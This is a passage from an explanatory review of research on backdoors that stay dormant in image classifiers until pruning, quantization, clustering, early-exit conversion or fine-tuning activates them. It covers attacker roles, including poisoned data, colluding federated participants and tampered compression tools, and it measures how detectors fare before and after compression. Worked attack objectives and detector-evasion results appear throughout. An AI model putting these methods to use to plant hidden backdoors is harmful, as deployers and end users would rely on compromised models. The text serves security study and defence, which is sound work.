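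| GTSRB, MobileNet | 98.1 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 99.2 ± 0.2 |

Before pruning, the trigger lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, so a tester who tried the white square would have seen almost no effect. After pruning, the backdoor worked in every model, since the means and standard deviations rule out any success rate below about 70%. By contrast, some of the distilled quantization attacks apparently failed completely.

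Pruning reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points, more than quantization did. The largest loss was for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues consider this normal for compression, and a deployer who expects some loss from pruning would probably agree. But the paper does not report how much accuracy clean models lose under the same pruning, so the backdoor's share of the loss is unknown.

The distilled attack also performed better with pruning than with quantization. Under quantization it was less reliable than the basic objective, but under pruning it had a higher success rate in four of the six settings. It was clearly worse only for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the basic objective reached 97.7%. This fits Tian and colleagues' view that pruning leaves the attacker more room than rounding does. More accurate predictions of the layer rates may also have helped. The attacker bases these predictions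 on a clean model, and the tool is likely to assign similar rates to a model that closely imitates it.

### When the rate or the method differs

When models were trained for a pruning rate of exactly 0.3, their attack success rate often fell quickly if the deployer chose another pruning rate. Training for the whole range from 0.3 to 0.5 largely solved this. Across that range, the attack success rate stayed above 89% in all but one case, VGG-16 on GTSRB at a pruning rate of 0.3, where it was 65%. Pruning this lightly may have left some of the filters that suppress the trigger, which could explain the weaker result, but Tian and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

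The paper describes attack success outside the range as "reasonably high" and shows it only in graphs. A deployer is unlikely to go far above the range, because clean accuracy eventually becomes too low for the model to be useful.

In one experiment, the attacker prepared for the wrong pruning method. The deployer used the same automatic tool but ranked filters by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This made little difference, and in most settings the attack's success rate was still above 90% over the likely range of pruning rates. A filter whose weights are all small has a low score under either norm, so both rankings tend to select the same filters for deletion.

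The other experiment used FPGM, which removes the filters closest to the geometric median of a layer's filters instead of ranking filters by size. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters in the layer, and the filters near it are assumed to be the easiest for the remaining ones to replace. The deployer in this experiment also did not use the automatic tool.

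FPGM pruning made clean accuracy unacceptable before it reached the rates the attacker had trained for, so Tian and colleagues looked at lighter pruning that a deployer might accept. The distilled attack for unknown rates still succeeded on more than 70% of triggered images in four of the six settings (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and all three networks on GTSRB), and on more than 95% in two of those four. With the basic objective, only VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on GTSRB had success rates above 50%. Random guessing would produce 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, so even the weaker results represent a working backdoor.

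Pruning backdoors were more robust to a method the attacker did not expect than the same group's quantization backdoors, which did not transfer between PyTorch's two backends. One likely reason is that a quantization backdoor depends on many tiny rounding shifts, all of which can change with a new scale, whereas a pruning backdoor still activates if the new method removes enough of the same filters.

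### If the deployer retrains the model

All these results depend on the deployer not fine-tuning the model (training it further on clean images) during or after pruning. This is a strong assumption because, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, automatic tools often fine-tune a model while pruning it so that they can remove more. The experiments used one of two methods in NNI that developers had adapted to work without fine-tuning.

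They justify leaving out retraining by saying that a deployer may not have the data. If the training set is private and the publisher releases only a small sample of images, the sample may be enough to choose layer rates but not to retrain the network. That is realistic for some downloaded models. But Han and colleagues pruned networks without losing accuracy by retraining what remained. Egashira and colleagues also note that removing whole blocks of weights, as filter pruning does, typically reduces accuracy more or requires extensive retraining. A deployer who has suitable images and has just lost four points of accuracy would have good reason to retrain.

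Retraining the pruned model could weaken or remove the backdoor, because it changes the surviving filters, which carry the backdoor. The success rates in the table apply only when the deployer prunes the model and doesn't retrain it. Tian and colleagues likewise assume that the deployer does not modify the model before compressing it.

The assumption is more natural when the deployer deletes individual weights. This type of pruning can remove a large share of a model's weights with little loss of accuracy, usually without retraining. Egashira and colleagues give this as one reason to study it in language models.

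### Pruning individual weights

Evans and Tanner tested this type of pruning on image classifiers in 2026. They removed the weights with the smallest absolute values and trained each backdoored model against copies with 10%, 20% and 50% of the weights removed. They repeated each experiment five times, and the table shows the mean attack success rates as percentages.

| Dataset and network | Unpruned | 10% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
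|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 16.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 12.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12.1 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 95.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.7 | 85.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 89.0 |

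Pruning 10% of the weights was enough to activate the backdoor in most of the networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results at that level had a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor worked in some models and hardly at all in others. It worked reliably once 20% of the weights were pruned.

MobileNetV2 needed much heavier pruning to activate the backdoor, even though the training had included the milder rates. Evans and Tanner attribute this to the network's design. Its blocks expand the signal into many channels and then compress it, and the expansion uses many very small weights. Magnitude pruning removes these first, so the main pathways stay intact until the deployer removes a large share of the weights. They did not test this explanation separately. It applies only to pruning individual weights, and the backdoors in Tian and colleagues' MobileNet models did activate when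 the deployer pruned 30% by removing whole filters.

The backdoor in MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet was also the least well hidden. The trigger already worked on 27% of images before pruning, and removing half of the weights reduced clean accuracy from 42.0% to 36.0%. A comparison model with an ordinary backdoor lost only 0.2 points. In the other seven cases, removing half of the weights reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

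### Could weight clustering do the same?

Clustering replaces each weight by the centre of its group, so it shifts weights much as rounding does. The earlier example with 25 trigger weights shows how this could activate a backdoor. Each weight is 0.056, the true class leads by 2, and the trigger therefore adds 1.4 and fails. Now suppose that k-means puts these weights into a group with 100 others, which are all 0.1 and have nothing to do with the trigger. The centre of the group is the mean:

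(25 × 0.056 + 100 × 0.1) / 125 = 0.0912.

After clustering, the trigger adds 25 × 0.0912 = 2.28, and the target class wins by 0.28.

The shifts within a group add up to zero because the centre is the mean of its members. Here, the 25 trigger weights rise by 0.0352 each and the other 100 fall by 0.0088 each, so the increases and decreases both total 0.88. An attacker would need to raise weights that the trigger uses and lower weights where a decrease does little harm. With many other weights in the group, each decrease is small, so clean accuracy might barely change.

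Clustering can also be coarser than 8-bit rounding. Han and colleagues used 256 shared values in each convolutional layer of AlexNet but only 32 in each fully connected layer. If 32 centres were spread evenly from −0.64 to 0.64, they would be about 0.04 apart, roughly eight times the step in the 8-bit example. Larger shifts in the weights would make it easier for an attacker to create a model that behaves differently after compression.

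However, the result of clustering is harder to predict than that of rounding. A rounded weight depends only on its original value and the scale, whereas a clustered weight depends on every weight in its group, and the grouping depends on the whole layer. If the 100 other weights in the example were 0.07 instead of 0.1, the centre would be 0.0672, and the trigger would add only 1.68 and fail, even though its own 25 weights had not changed. If the deployer chose more groups, the 25 weights might form their own group and keep the value 0.056.

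The deployer's choice of algorithm also affects how well an attacker can predict the clusters. K-means starts from initial centres and improves them step by step, so different starting points can produce different groups. Han and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them. Spacing the centres evenly between the smallest and largest weight preserved accuracy best, and an attacker could reproduce this choice exactly. Random starting centres would be much harder to anticipate. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) describes further variants, including one that gives more influence to weights whose changes affect the model's error more, and one that replaces k-means with dynamic programming. Han and colleagues also retrained the shared values after grouping the weights, which would move the centres again.

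An attacker could try to handle this uncertainty by training against several clustered copies, as Tian and colleagues did with several pruning rates, but it is unclear whether that would work. The first version of their paper mentions clustering only as an early compression method and focuses on 8-bit quantization because it is fast and widely supported. Evans and Tanner tested rounding, pruning and low-rank compression, but not clustering. The idea that clustering could activate a backdoor is therefore inferred from the mechanism, and the arithmetic above shows only that the necessary shifts are possible.

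## Who could plant such a backdoor, and at what stage?

A malicious trainer is the best-studied attacker. Researchers have also described attacks by a few participants in a shared training project, by people who only supply images, and by whoever carries out the compression. These attackers have to guess more about the process when they control less of it.

### A trainer with full control

In the attacks by Tian et al., Ma et al. and Hong et al., the trainer controls the training images, the loss and the released weights. Controlling the loss matters because a triggered image needs one label for the released model and another for its compressed copy, while ordinary training data gives each image only one label.

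The usual assumption is still that the attacker controls training. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which presents an attack on language models converted to the GGUF file format, describes quantization attacks in general as requiring control of both the dataset and the training procedure.

Someone other than the model's original developer can add the backdoor. Hong and colleagues took clean networks that had been trained for 200 epochs and added the backdoor with only 50 more. An attacker with suitable images could therefore download a respected model, retrain it and upload the altered copy.

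### Colluding participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones, train one model together without their data leaving the device. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some participants. They train it on their own data and return the changes to the weights, which the server combines. Many systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined change to the server, so it cannot inspect what any one participant sent.

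Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning with 100 participants, who trained an AlexNet model on CIFAR-10 with 500 images each. The attacker controlled five participants. The server picked ten participants at random in each round. The attacker's five trained normally for about 2,000 rounds, until the model was reasonably accurate, and then began computing their updates with the backdoor objective. After 350 more rounds, the attack success rate at 4 bits had risen from 20% to 81%. In full precision, it stayed below 20%, and accuracy was above 78%.

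The backdoor grew even though the five malicious participants had little influence in any single round. Each round used ten of the 100 participants, so it had only about a 42% chance of including any of the five, and in most rounds all the changes came from honest participants. The five also did not know what the others sent or how the server combined the changes.

The 81% result is less alarming than it looks, because it was measured at 4-bit quantization. In a parallel experiment, the five participants tried to ruin the shared model's overall accuracy. At 4 bits, its accuracy was only 44% before their attack and 26% afterwards. A deployer would probably have rejected the 4-bit model even without an attack, so a result at 8 bits would be better evidence of the practical danger. An attacker would also have to compromise 50,000 devices to control five per cent of a system of a million phones.

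### Someone who only supplies images

*Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) claims that an attacker needs no access to the training process. In the proposed attack, the attacker adds manipulated images to a dataset that someone else uses to train a model. This is called data poisoning, and here it requires no knowledge of the model. The trainer unknowingly produces a model with a dormant backdoor, which quantization activates.

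The attack in *BadNets* also relied on poisoned data, but its backdoor was active from the start. A dormant backdoor is harder to plant this way, because the attacker can neither add a loss term for the quantized copy nor adjust the weights. The attacker can still choose the trigger. Huynh and colleagues train a generator, which is a network that produces the trigger pattern, alternately with a surrogate for the unknown target model. The surrogate presumably shows how a model trained on the poisoned images would behave, and the generator adapts the pattern to it. The attack depends on the pattern having the same effect in the target model. Huynh and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on the celebrity portraits of CelebA and on ImageNet10, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, and against leading backdoor defences.

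If the claim holds up, many more people could carry out the attack. Anyone who publishes a dataset, labels images for a company or posts pictures that others collect from the web might be able to contribute poisoned examples, so trusting whoever trains the model would no longer be enough. Hong and colleagues offer the reassurance that a user with enough data and computing power can keep full control by training a low-precision model from scratch. The claim would weaken that reassurance, because such users often don't control where their images come from.

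A poisoner is also at a disadvantage compared with a malicious trainer, who can convert the finished model and check the backdoor. The poisoner has to wait for someone else's training run and may never see the result. Quantization can also weaken poisoned data. *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that existing poisons designed to lower a model's accuracy often had little effect on quantized models. New poisons that took quantization into account worked up to 90% better. These attacks use no trigger, so the results do not contradict Huynh and colleagues, but they suggest that a poisoner has to plan for quantization from the beginning.

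### Attackers who carry out the compression

An attacker who compresses the model doesn't have to predict how someone else will compress it. In *RIBAC*, the attacker is the person or service that prunes a clean model. The paper gives two reasons why this is realistic. First, large models usually come from trusted developers or go through careful tests, while few people scrutinize the compression. Second, compression is the last step before deployment, so whatever the attacker adds then goes straight to users' devices.

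Of the four requirements for a compression-activated backdoor, the clean original already meets the two that concern the released model. The attacker only has to train the pruned model *f̂*, by minimizing

L = l(f̂(x), y) + β · l(f̂(x + τ), t),

where τ is the trigger, a faint pattern added to the whole image, and β balances the two terms. The attacker can adjust the choice of weights to delete, the values of the remaining weights and the trigger itself. No pixel value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which makes the trigger practically invisible.

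In one experiment, the weights kept their original values, and training adjusted only the trigger and the choice of weights to prune. The attack still had a very high success rate, with a slight loss of clean accuracy. Choosing which weights to prune can therefore create most of the backdoor, though part of the effect may come from the trigger. A carefully optimized faint pattern can also mislead a network that has no backdoor.

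The full method then retrains the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate for a single target class was at least 99.7%, even when only one weight in 32 remained. At that level of pruning, the attacked CIFAR-10 model had 91.8% clean accuracy, compared with 91.5% for ordinary magnitude pruning and 93.1% for a more refined method. A customer of a dishonest compression service would see nothing unusual in that accuracy. Planting an ordinary backdoor first and pruning afterwards worked much worse. On Tiny ImageNet with one weight in eight remaining, this approach reduced accuracy to 1.6%, compared with about 60% for *RIBAC*.

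*Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a provider of already quantized models, which some users prefer to download because quantizing a network well takes expertise. The provider prepares a full-precision model in which the trigger has no effect, quantizes it normally and publishes the quantized model, which has an attack success rate of nearly 100%.

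This provider could publish a quantized model with an ordinary backdoor, but a full-precision original in which the backdoor is dormant gives the provider deniability. If users become suspicious and examine the original, the trigger does nothing, and they have difficulty tracing the attack to the provider. Pan and colleagues add that in 2021 almost no working method existed for checking whether a quantized network was trustworthy.

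In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, the model is clean and its provider is honest, but malicious code in the quantization software rounds some weights to make the trigger work and the rest to preserve accuracy. The code needs only the calibration images that the user already supplies. Because it runs wherever the user quantizes the model, the attacker never has to see the model or the images. The attack success rate was nearly 100% in most cases, and for one VGG-16 model it was 100% with a 0.8% loss of accuracy.

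The paper presents this attack as easier than earlier ones, which it says require control of both training and quantization. That is not quite right, because the trainers in the early studies leave quantization to the deployer. It is fairer to say that a trainer's attack can fail if the deployer uses an unexpected quantization method, while tampered software determines the method itself.

### Early exits and fine-tuning

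Converting a model to an early-exit network, another deployment step that can activate a backdoor, adds small classifiers to the model's intermediate layers. If one of them classifies an image with enough confidence, the network outputs that prediction and skips the remaining layers. A phone can then handle easy images itself and send only the difficult ones to a server.

In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a model's early layers to make an image with the trigger look like the target class, while the later layers correct the mistake. The released model has no early exits, so every image passes through all its layers. When the deployer adds exits and trains them on clean images, images with the trigger leave the network before the correction. The attacker doesn't know where the exits will be, so the attacker trains all layers in the first 80% of the network this way.

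In the released models, the attack success rate was at most 1.8%. After conversion, it was between 78% and 99.9% for ResNet-56 and VGG-16, and between 40% and 99.8% for MobileNet, depending on the dataset and the position of the first exit. Even before conversion, the trigger lowered the models' accuracy by 4.5 to 22 percentage points, which a tester who tried the right pattern might have noticed. Dong and colleagues attribute this loss to the trigger, a checkerboard 7 pixels wide, covering part of the picture. But it covers only about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, and without the same test on clean models it is unclear whether this accounts for the whole loss.

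Fine-tuning is harder to predict than rounding because it depends on the user's data, but Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), report an attack that needs no knowledge of that data. They worked with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that users often adapt to new tasks. During training, the attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet and adjusts the model so that the trigger works after those steps. The attacker also trains the released model to imitate a clean one.

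The simulated steps predicted real fine-tuning well. On five other image datasets, the attack success rate rose from below 1% to above 99% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. On one of these datasets, the rate was still 96.5% when the user retrained the entire model. In contrast, the success rate of an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor on the same dataset fell from 91.2% to 4.5% after fine-tuning when the attacker had prepared it with ImageNet alone.

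The attack seems to work only if the user's task includes the attacker's target class. Still, it complicates a cautious deployer's choices, because retraining on clean data removed the quantization backdoor of Hong and colleagues but would activate one prepared by Li, Wang and colleagues.

### How realistic are these attackers?

The table compares what each attacker controls with what the attacker still has to guess.

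| Attacker | Controls | Has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer, or someone who republishes a model | Training data, loss, released weights | Whether and how the deployer compresses the model |
| Participants in federated learning | Their own data and updates | The same, and what the other participants send |
| Supplier of images | Part of the training data | The same as a trainer, and the network and the outcome of its training |
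| Provider of quantized models | Weights and conversion | Whether anyone will use the model |
| Compression service or tampered tool | The conversion | Which model the user will bring |

An attacker can often guess how a deployer will compress a model, because many people keep the default settings of a few common tools. Hong and colleagues point out that PyTorch and TensorFlow quantize with a separate scale for each filter by default, and their attack transferred best from that setting. A wrong guess about the converter or the pruning rate can still leave the backdoor dormant.

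A trainer also has to guess whether the deployer will adapt the model to another task. In one test, Hong and colleagues took a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model and retrained only its last layer to recognize the CIFAR-10 classes. The backdoor survived, but the new classifier assigned 70% of the images with the trigger to birds instead of the class the attacker had chosen.

In every scenario, the attacker must also get the trigger into an image that the deployed model will classify. This is easiest when outsiders submit the images, for example to a service that checks uploaded photographs. Traffic signs are harder because the position and size of a sticker in the image change as a car approaches, whereas most of the experiments insert the trigger digitally at a fixed place. Dong and colleagues suggest that someone could stick their checkerboard trigger on a sign. This is plausible because Gu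 and colleagues designed sticker triggers for signs in *BadNets*. The faint pattern in *RIBAC* covers the whole image and would be very hard to reproduce on a physical object.

An attacker has reason to hide a backdoor until compression only if someone tests the released model for backdoors. Otherwise, an ordinary backdoor is simpler and works whether or not the deployer compresses the model. Such tests were still uncommon in 2021, and better screening of full-precision models would make the attack more attractive. This reasoning does not apply to tampered compression tools, which let an attacker reach users who download only clean models.

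*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* cites several incidents as evidence that such tampering could happen. The security firm Checkmarx uncovered an attack that used fake Python software infrastructure and affected more than 170,000 users. In a 2019 lawsuit, a start-up accused Tencent Cloud of deliberately making its model perform worse. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance allegedly inserted malicious code into the company's system for training AI models.

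The Checkmarx case shows that attackers can reach many developers through software those developers install, and the allegation against the ByteDance intern illustrates the risk from insiders. None of these incidents involved a backdoor activated by compression. The evidence for that attack comes from models that researchers built for their own experiments.

A real case could be difficult to recognize, because a few misread images would look like the mistakes that every classifier makes.

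## Can tests find it before or after compression?

Backdoor tests often miss a compression-activated backdoor in the released model because most look for the effects of a trigger, and the trigger has almost no effect before compression. Tests on the compressed model find the backdoor more often, but some detectors are unreliable there and others cannot run properly on a quantized model.

### What the detectors look for

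Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class *k*, it searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, so that the altered image

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

is assigned to class *k* whatever the original image *x* shows. The search also keeps the pattern as small as possible. In a clean model, every class needs a fairly large pattern. If the model has an active backdoor, a small pattern like the trigger is enough for the target class. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the size *n*ₖ of each class's pattern with the median size:

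anomaly index = |nₖ − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their median. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* describes an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 model whose target class needed a pattern of size 215.6. The median size was 282.1 and the MAD was 15.4, so the index was about 2.9. When a backdoor is dormant, its trigger does not move images into the target class, so that class should need as large a pattern as the others.

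STRIP examines images instead of the model. It makes perhaps 20 copies of an incoming image, blends each with a different clean image and compares the predictions. Blending usually changes the prediction for a clean image, but an active trigger keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one class and 3.3 if ten classes are equally likely. Low entropy across the blended copies indicates a trigger. A dormant trigger doesn't hold the prediction in place, so the entropy should look normal. STRIP also needs an image that contains the trigger, which makes it more useful for monitoring a running system than for inspecting a downloaded model.

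Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) changes the activation of one neuron at a time to find those that push the output towards one class. It then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious neurons and measures how often that trigger works. Some neurons may still respond to a dormant trigger while other parts of the network cancel their effect, as the small filters did in the pruning example. Stimulating one of these neurons alone could change the prediction. But an image with the reconstructed trigger would also activate the parts that cancel the neuron's effect, so the trigger's measured success rate should be low.

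In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the tester trains many "shadow" models, half clean and half backdoored, and feeds them all the same inputs. The tester then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. This method depends least on a working trigger, because preparing a dormant backdoor might leave other traces in a model's outputs. But a meta-classifier trained only on active backdoors may miss them.

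### Tests on released models

Tian and colleagues tested their released models with MNTD and Neural Cleanse. For MNTD, they trained 4,096 shadow models for each combination of dataset and network. Half of these had ordinary backdoors with various triggers and target classes, and none had been prepared for compression. They then trained five meta-classifiers and averaged their results.

The table uses AUC to compare ordinary backdoors with those that quantization activates. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the distilled attack, the attacker trained the released model to resemble a clean one.

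| Dataset and network | MNTD: ordinary | MNTD: basic objective | MNTD: distilled | Neural Cleanse: ordinary | Neural Cleanse: basic objective | Neural Cleanse: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
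| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Both detectors had more trouble finding dormant backdoors than ordinary ones. The exception was MNTD on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, where the meta-classifier did not train properly and detected even ordinary backdoors poorly.

A tester also has to choose a threshold. Tian and colleagues calculated what share of backdoored models each detector would find with its threshold set to wrongly flag at most 10% of clean models. Averaged over the six settings, MNTD found 72% of the ordinary backdoors, 33% of the quantization backdoors trained with the basic objective and 43% of those from the distilled attack. Neural Cleanse found 87%, 30% and 17%, respectively.

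The backdoors were not always well hidden. For MobileNet on CIFAR-10, MNTD found 68% of the distilled quantization backdoors, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. It also found 68% of the distilled pruning backdoors prepared for a range of pruning rates. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their quantization attacks on CIFAR-10 were relatively easy to detect.

Even a detector with a 68% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate would give a repository many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 submitted models had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 7 of them, along with 99 of the 990 clean models. Maintainers would then need a way to investigate more than 100 models to find those 7.

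The percentages are also imprecise. Each AUC is based on only five backdoored models and ten clean ones, so detecting one more or one fewer backdoored model changes a single detector's success rate by 20 percentage points. For MobileNet on CIFAR-10, the 68% has a standard deviation of 27 points across the five meta-classifiers.

At its usual threshold, an anomaly index of 2, Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged six of the ten clean MobileNet models for GTSRB, so Tian and colleagues relied on the AUC instead. The detector rarely identified the right target class. For example, it perfectly separated clean ResNet-18 models for GTSRB from those that the basic objective had prepared for a range of pruning rates. But its AUC fell from 1 to 0.2 when the researchers scored it on the attacker's actual target class, which means it had detected something unusual about these models other than the backdoor.

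### Why some scores were worse than guessing

On GTSRB, MNTD's AUC for quantization backdoors trained with the basic objective was between 0.05 and 0.31. For some pruning backdoors, it was as low as 0.01. An AUC near zero means the detector separates clean models from backdoored ones almost perfectly but gives the clean models the more suspicious scores.

Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was reacting to training for compression and not to the backdoor. To check this, they trained new models with the basic objective but without the terms for triggered images, so the models were prepared for compression but had no backdoor. When they tested MNTD on these models and ordinary clean ones, the AUCs on GTSRB were again very low, with 0.08 for VGG-16, 0.09 for ResNet-18 and 0.34 for MobileNet when the training was for quantization. On CIFAR-10, they were between 0.38 and 0.72. This is good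 evidence for their explanation, at least on GTSRB.

Reversing MNTD's classifications would make it a nearly perfect detector in this experiment, but it would not work well in a repository because honest developers also train models for quantization, and the reversed test would probably flag many of their models. Adding models trained for compression, both with and without backdoors, to the shadow models would be more promising. Tian and colleagues included neither kind, so their results don't show how well MNTD would perform if a tester prepared it as well as possible.

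### Four detectors before and after quantization

Ma and colleagues ran all four detectors on their released models and on the quantized versions. They chose a backdoor that should be easy to find, triggered by a small white square on images of any class.

| Detector | Ordinary backdoor in full precision | Released model, backdoor dormant | Quantized model, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | usually found | missed, with one misleading alarm | found in four of nine models |
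| STRIP | found | missed | found |
| ABS | missed | missed | missed |
| MNTD | unreliable | missed | missed |

Neural Cleanse gave eight of the nine released models an anomaly index below 2. The ninth, a ResNet-50 model for MNIST, had an index of 56.9, but the detector flagged classes 8 and 4 as the targets instead of the real target, class 0. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, four models had an index between 2.7 and 3.3. Ma and colleagues also report four detections in their text, but three of the models they name there do not have high values in their table.

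Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in the other five quantized models, but quantization may not have been the cause, because in at least two cases the test had also missed the ordinary backdoor in the full-precision model that the attack started from. The results for PyTorch Mobile were clearer. The released VGG-16 model had an index of 1.24, and the quantized versions had 2.57 for x86 processors and 3.32 for ARM.

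STRIP behaved as expected on a ResNet-50 model trained on CIFAR-10. Images with the trigger had much lower entropy than clean images while the ordinary backdoor was active, but the two groups overlapped in the released model. After quantization, the triggered images had low entropy again. Ma and colleagues saw the same tendency in other combinations of network and dataset.

To test ABS, Ma and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG-16 models on each of three datasets. ABS reports a backdoor if its best reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 88% of images, and it did not find the backdoors in either the released or the quantized models. Ma and colleagues suggest that 8-bit activations reach the end of their range too easily, so harmless neurons look like those that respond to the trigger. But ABS also missed the ordinary backdoors in full precision, which they attribute to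 its being designed for backdoors dominated by one or a few neurons. They found that such backdoors arise only when attackers put the trigger on a very large share of the training images, such as 50%, whereas 1.5% was enough for their own attack.

MNTD did no better than guessing on VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.50 for the released models and 0.47 for the quantized ones. At the threshold Ma and colleagues chose, it also classified the clean models as backdoored. They attribute MNTD's failure to quantization, which changes the outputs the meta-classifier relies on into integers from −128 to 127. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MNTD was also unreliable on their ordinary full-precision backdoors. Tian and colleagues also could not train the meta-classifier properly for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The failures of ABS and MNTD are therefore stronger evidence of the detectors'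 limitations than of an effect of quantization.

All four detectors missed the backdoor variant that works only on images of one class, both before and after quantization. The quantized model had an anomaly index of 0.96, well below the threshold. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS assume that the trigger works on any image, which is not true of this variant. The same type of backdoor also escaped Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD when it was active in full precision, so testing a version of the model in which the backdoor is active is not always enough to find it.

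### Evidence for testing the compressed model

The standard advice is to inspect a model in the form that will be deployed. Tian and colleagues tested it with the distilled attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same detectors as before. They tested backdoors designed for a known pruning rate after pruning at 0.3, and those designed for a range of rates after pruning at 0.4. The table gives the AUCs.

| Compression and network | MNTD before | MNTD after | Neural Cleanse before | Neural Cleanse after |
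|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, VGG-16 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.48 | not tested |
| Quantization, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Quantization, MobileNet | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Pruning at a known rate, VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Pruning at a known rate, ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Pruning at a known rate, MobileNet | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
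| Pruning at an unknown rate, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Pruning at an unknown rate, ResNet-18 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Pruning at an unknown rate, MobileNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Detection improved after compression in every case except Neural Cleanse on VGG-16 pruned at an unknown rate. In the pruned ResNet-18 and MobileNet models, Neural Cleanse also identified the correct target class, which it had rarely done before compression. This suggests that it was now finding the backdoor rather than a side effect of the training.

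Pruned models are easy to test because they have the same format as other floating-point models. Quantized models are harder to test because Neural Cleanse improves its pattern by following a gradient, and rounding makes that gradient zero almost everywhere. Tian and colleagues therefore did not run it on their quantized models. They suggest that the straight-through estimator, which the attack uses to train through rounding, might solve the problem, but they had not tried it.

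In other experiments, Neural Cleanse can work after quantization. Ma and colleagues had some success with it, and it easily detected most of the backdoors in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, where the attacker plants them during quantization. MNTD and several other detectors did poorly on those models. But MNTD did well on the quantized models of Tian and colleagues, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the attack and how testers set it up.

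An attacker can also try to keep the backdoor hidden after compression. Tian and colleagues combined their pruning attack with a published method for evading Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse's AUC then stayed at or below 0.7 before and after pruning. They report that MNTD could still detect these backdoors easily. Testing with more than one detector therefore helps, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor.

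Deployers may not have the resources to run all these tests. MNTD alone required 24,576 shadow models for the six settings in the study. Tian and colleagues propose that whoever distributes a model should also test it under a range of compression settings and publish the list of settings tested. Deployers who stay within those settings could then rely on the results. Ma and colleagues object that testing every quantized version multiplies the work, but the proposal would partly answer this because one organisation could run the tests for many users.

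### The case against: *Quantization Blindspots*

The main finding of *Quantization Blindspots*, a December 2025 preprint, is a 0% detection rate for ordinary backdoors after 8-bit quantization. This seems to undermine the advice to test the compressed model, because testing it would be pointless if quantization disabled detectors in general.

The figure comes from only two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. Each had an ordinary backdoor that was active before and after quantization. Five defences were tested on each model. In full precision, two of the ten tests succeeded, both with Neural Cleanse. None succeeded after 8-bit quantization, so the drop from 20% to 0% reflects two changed results from one detector.

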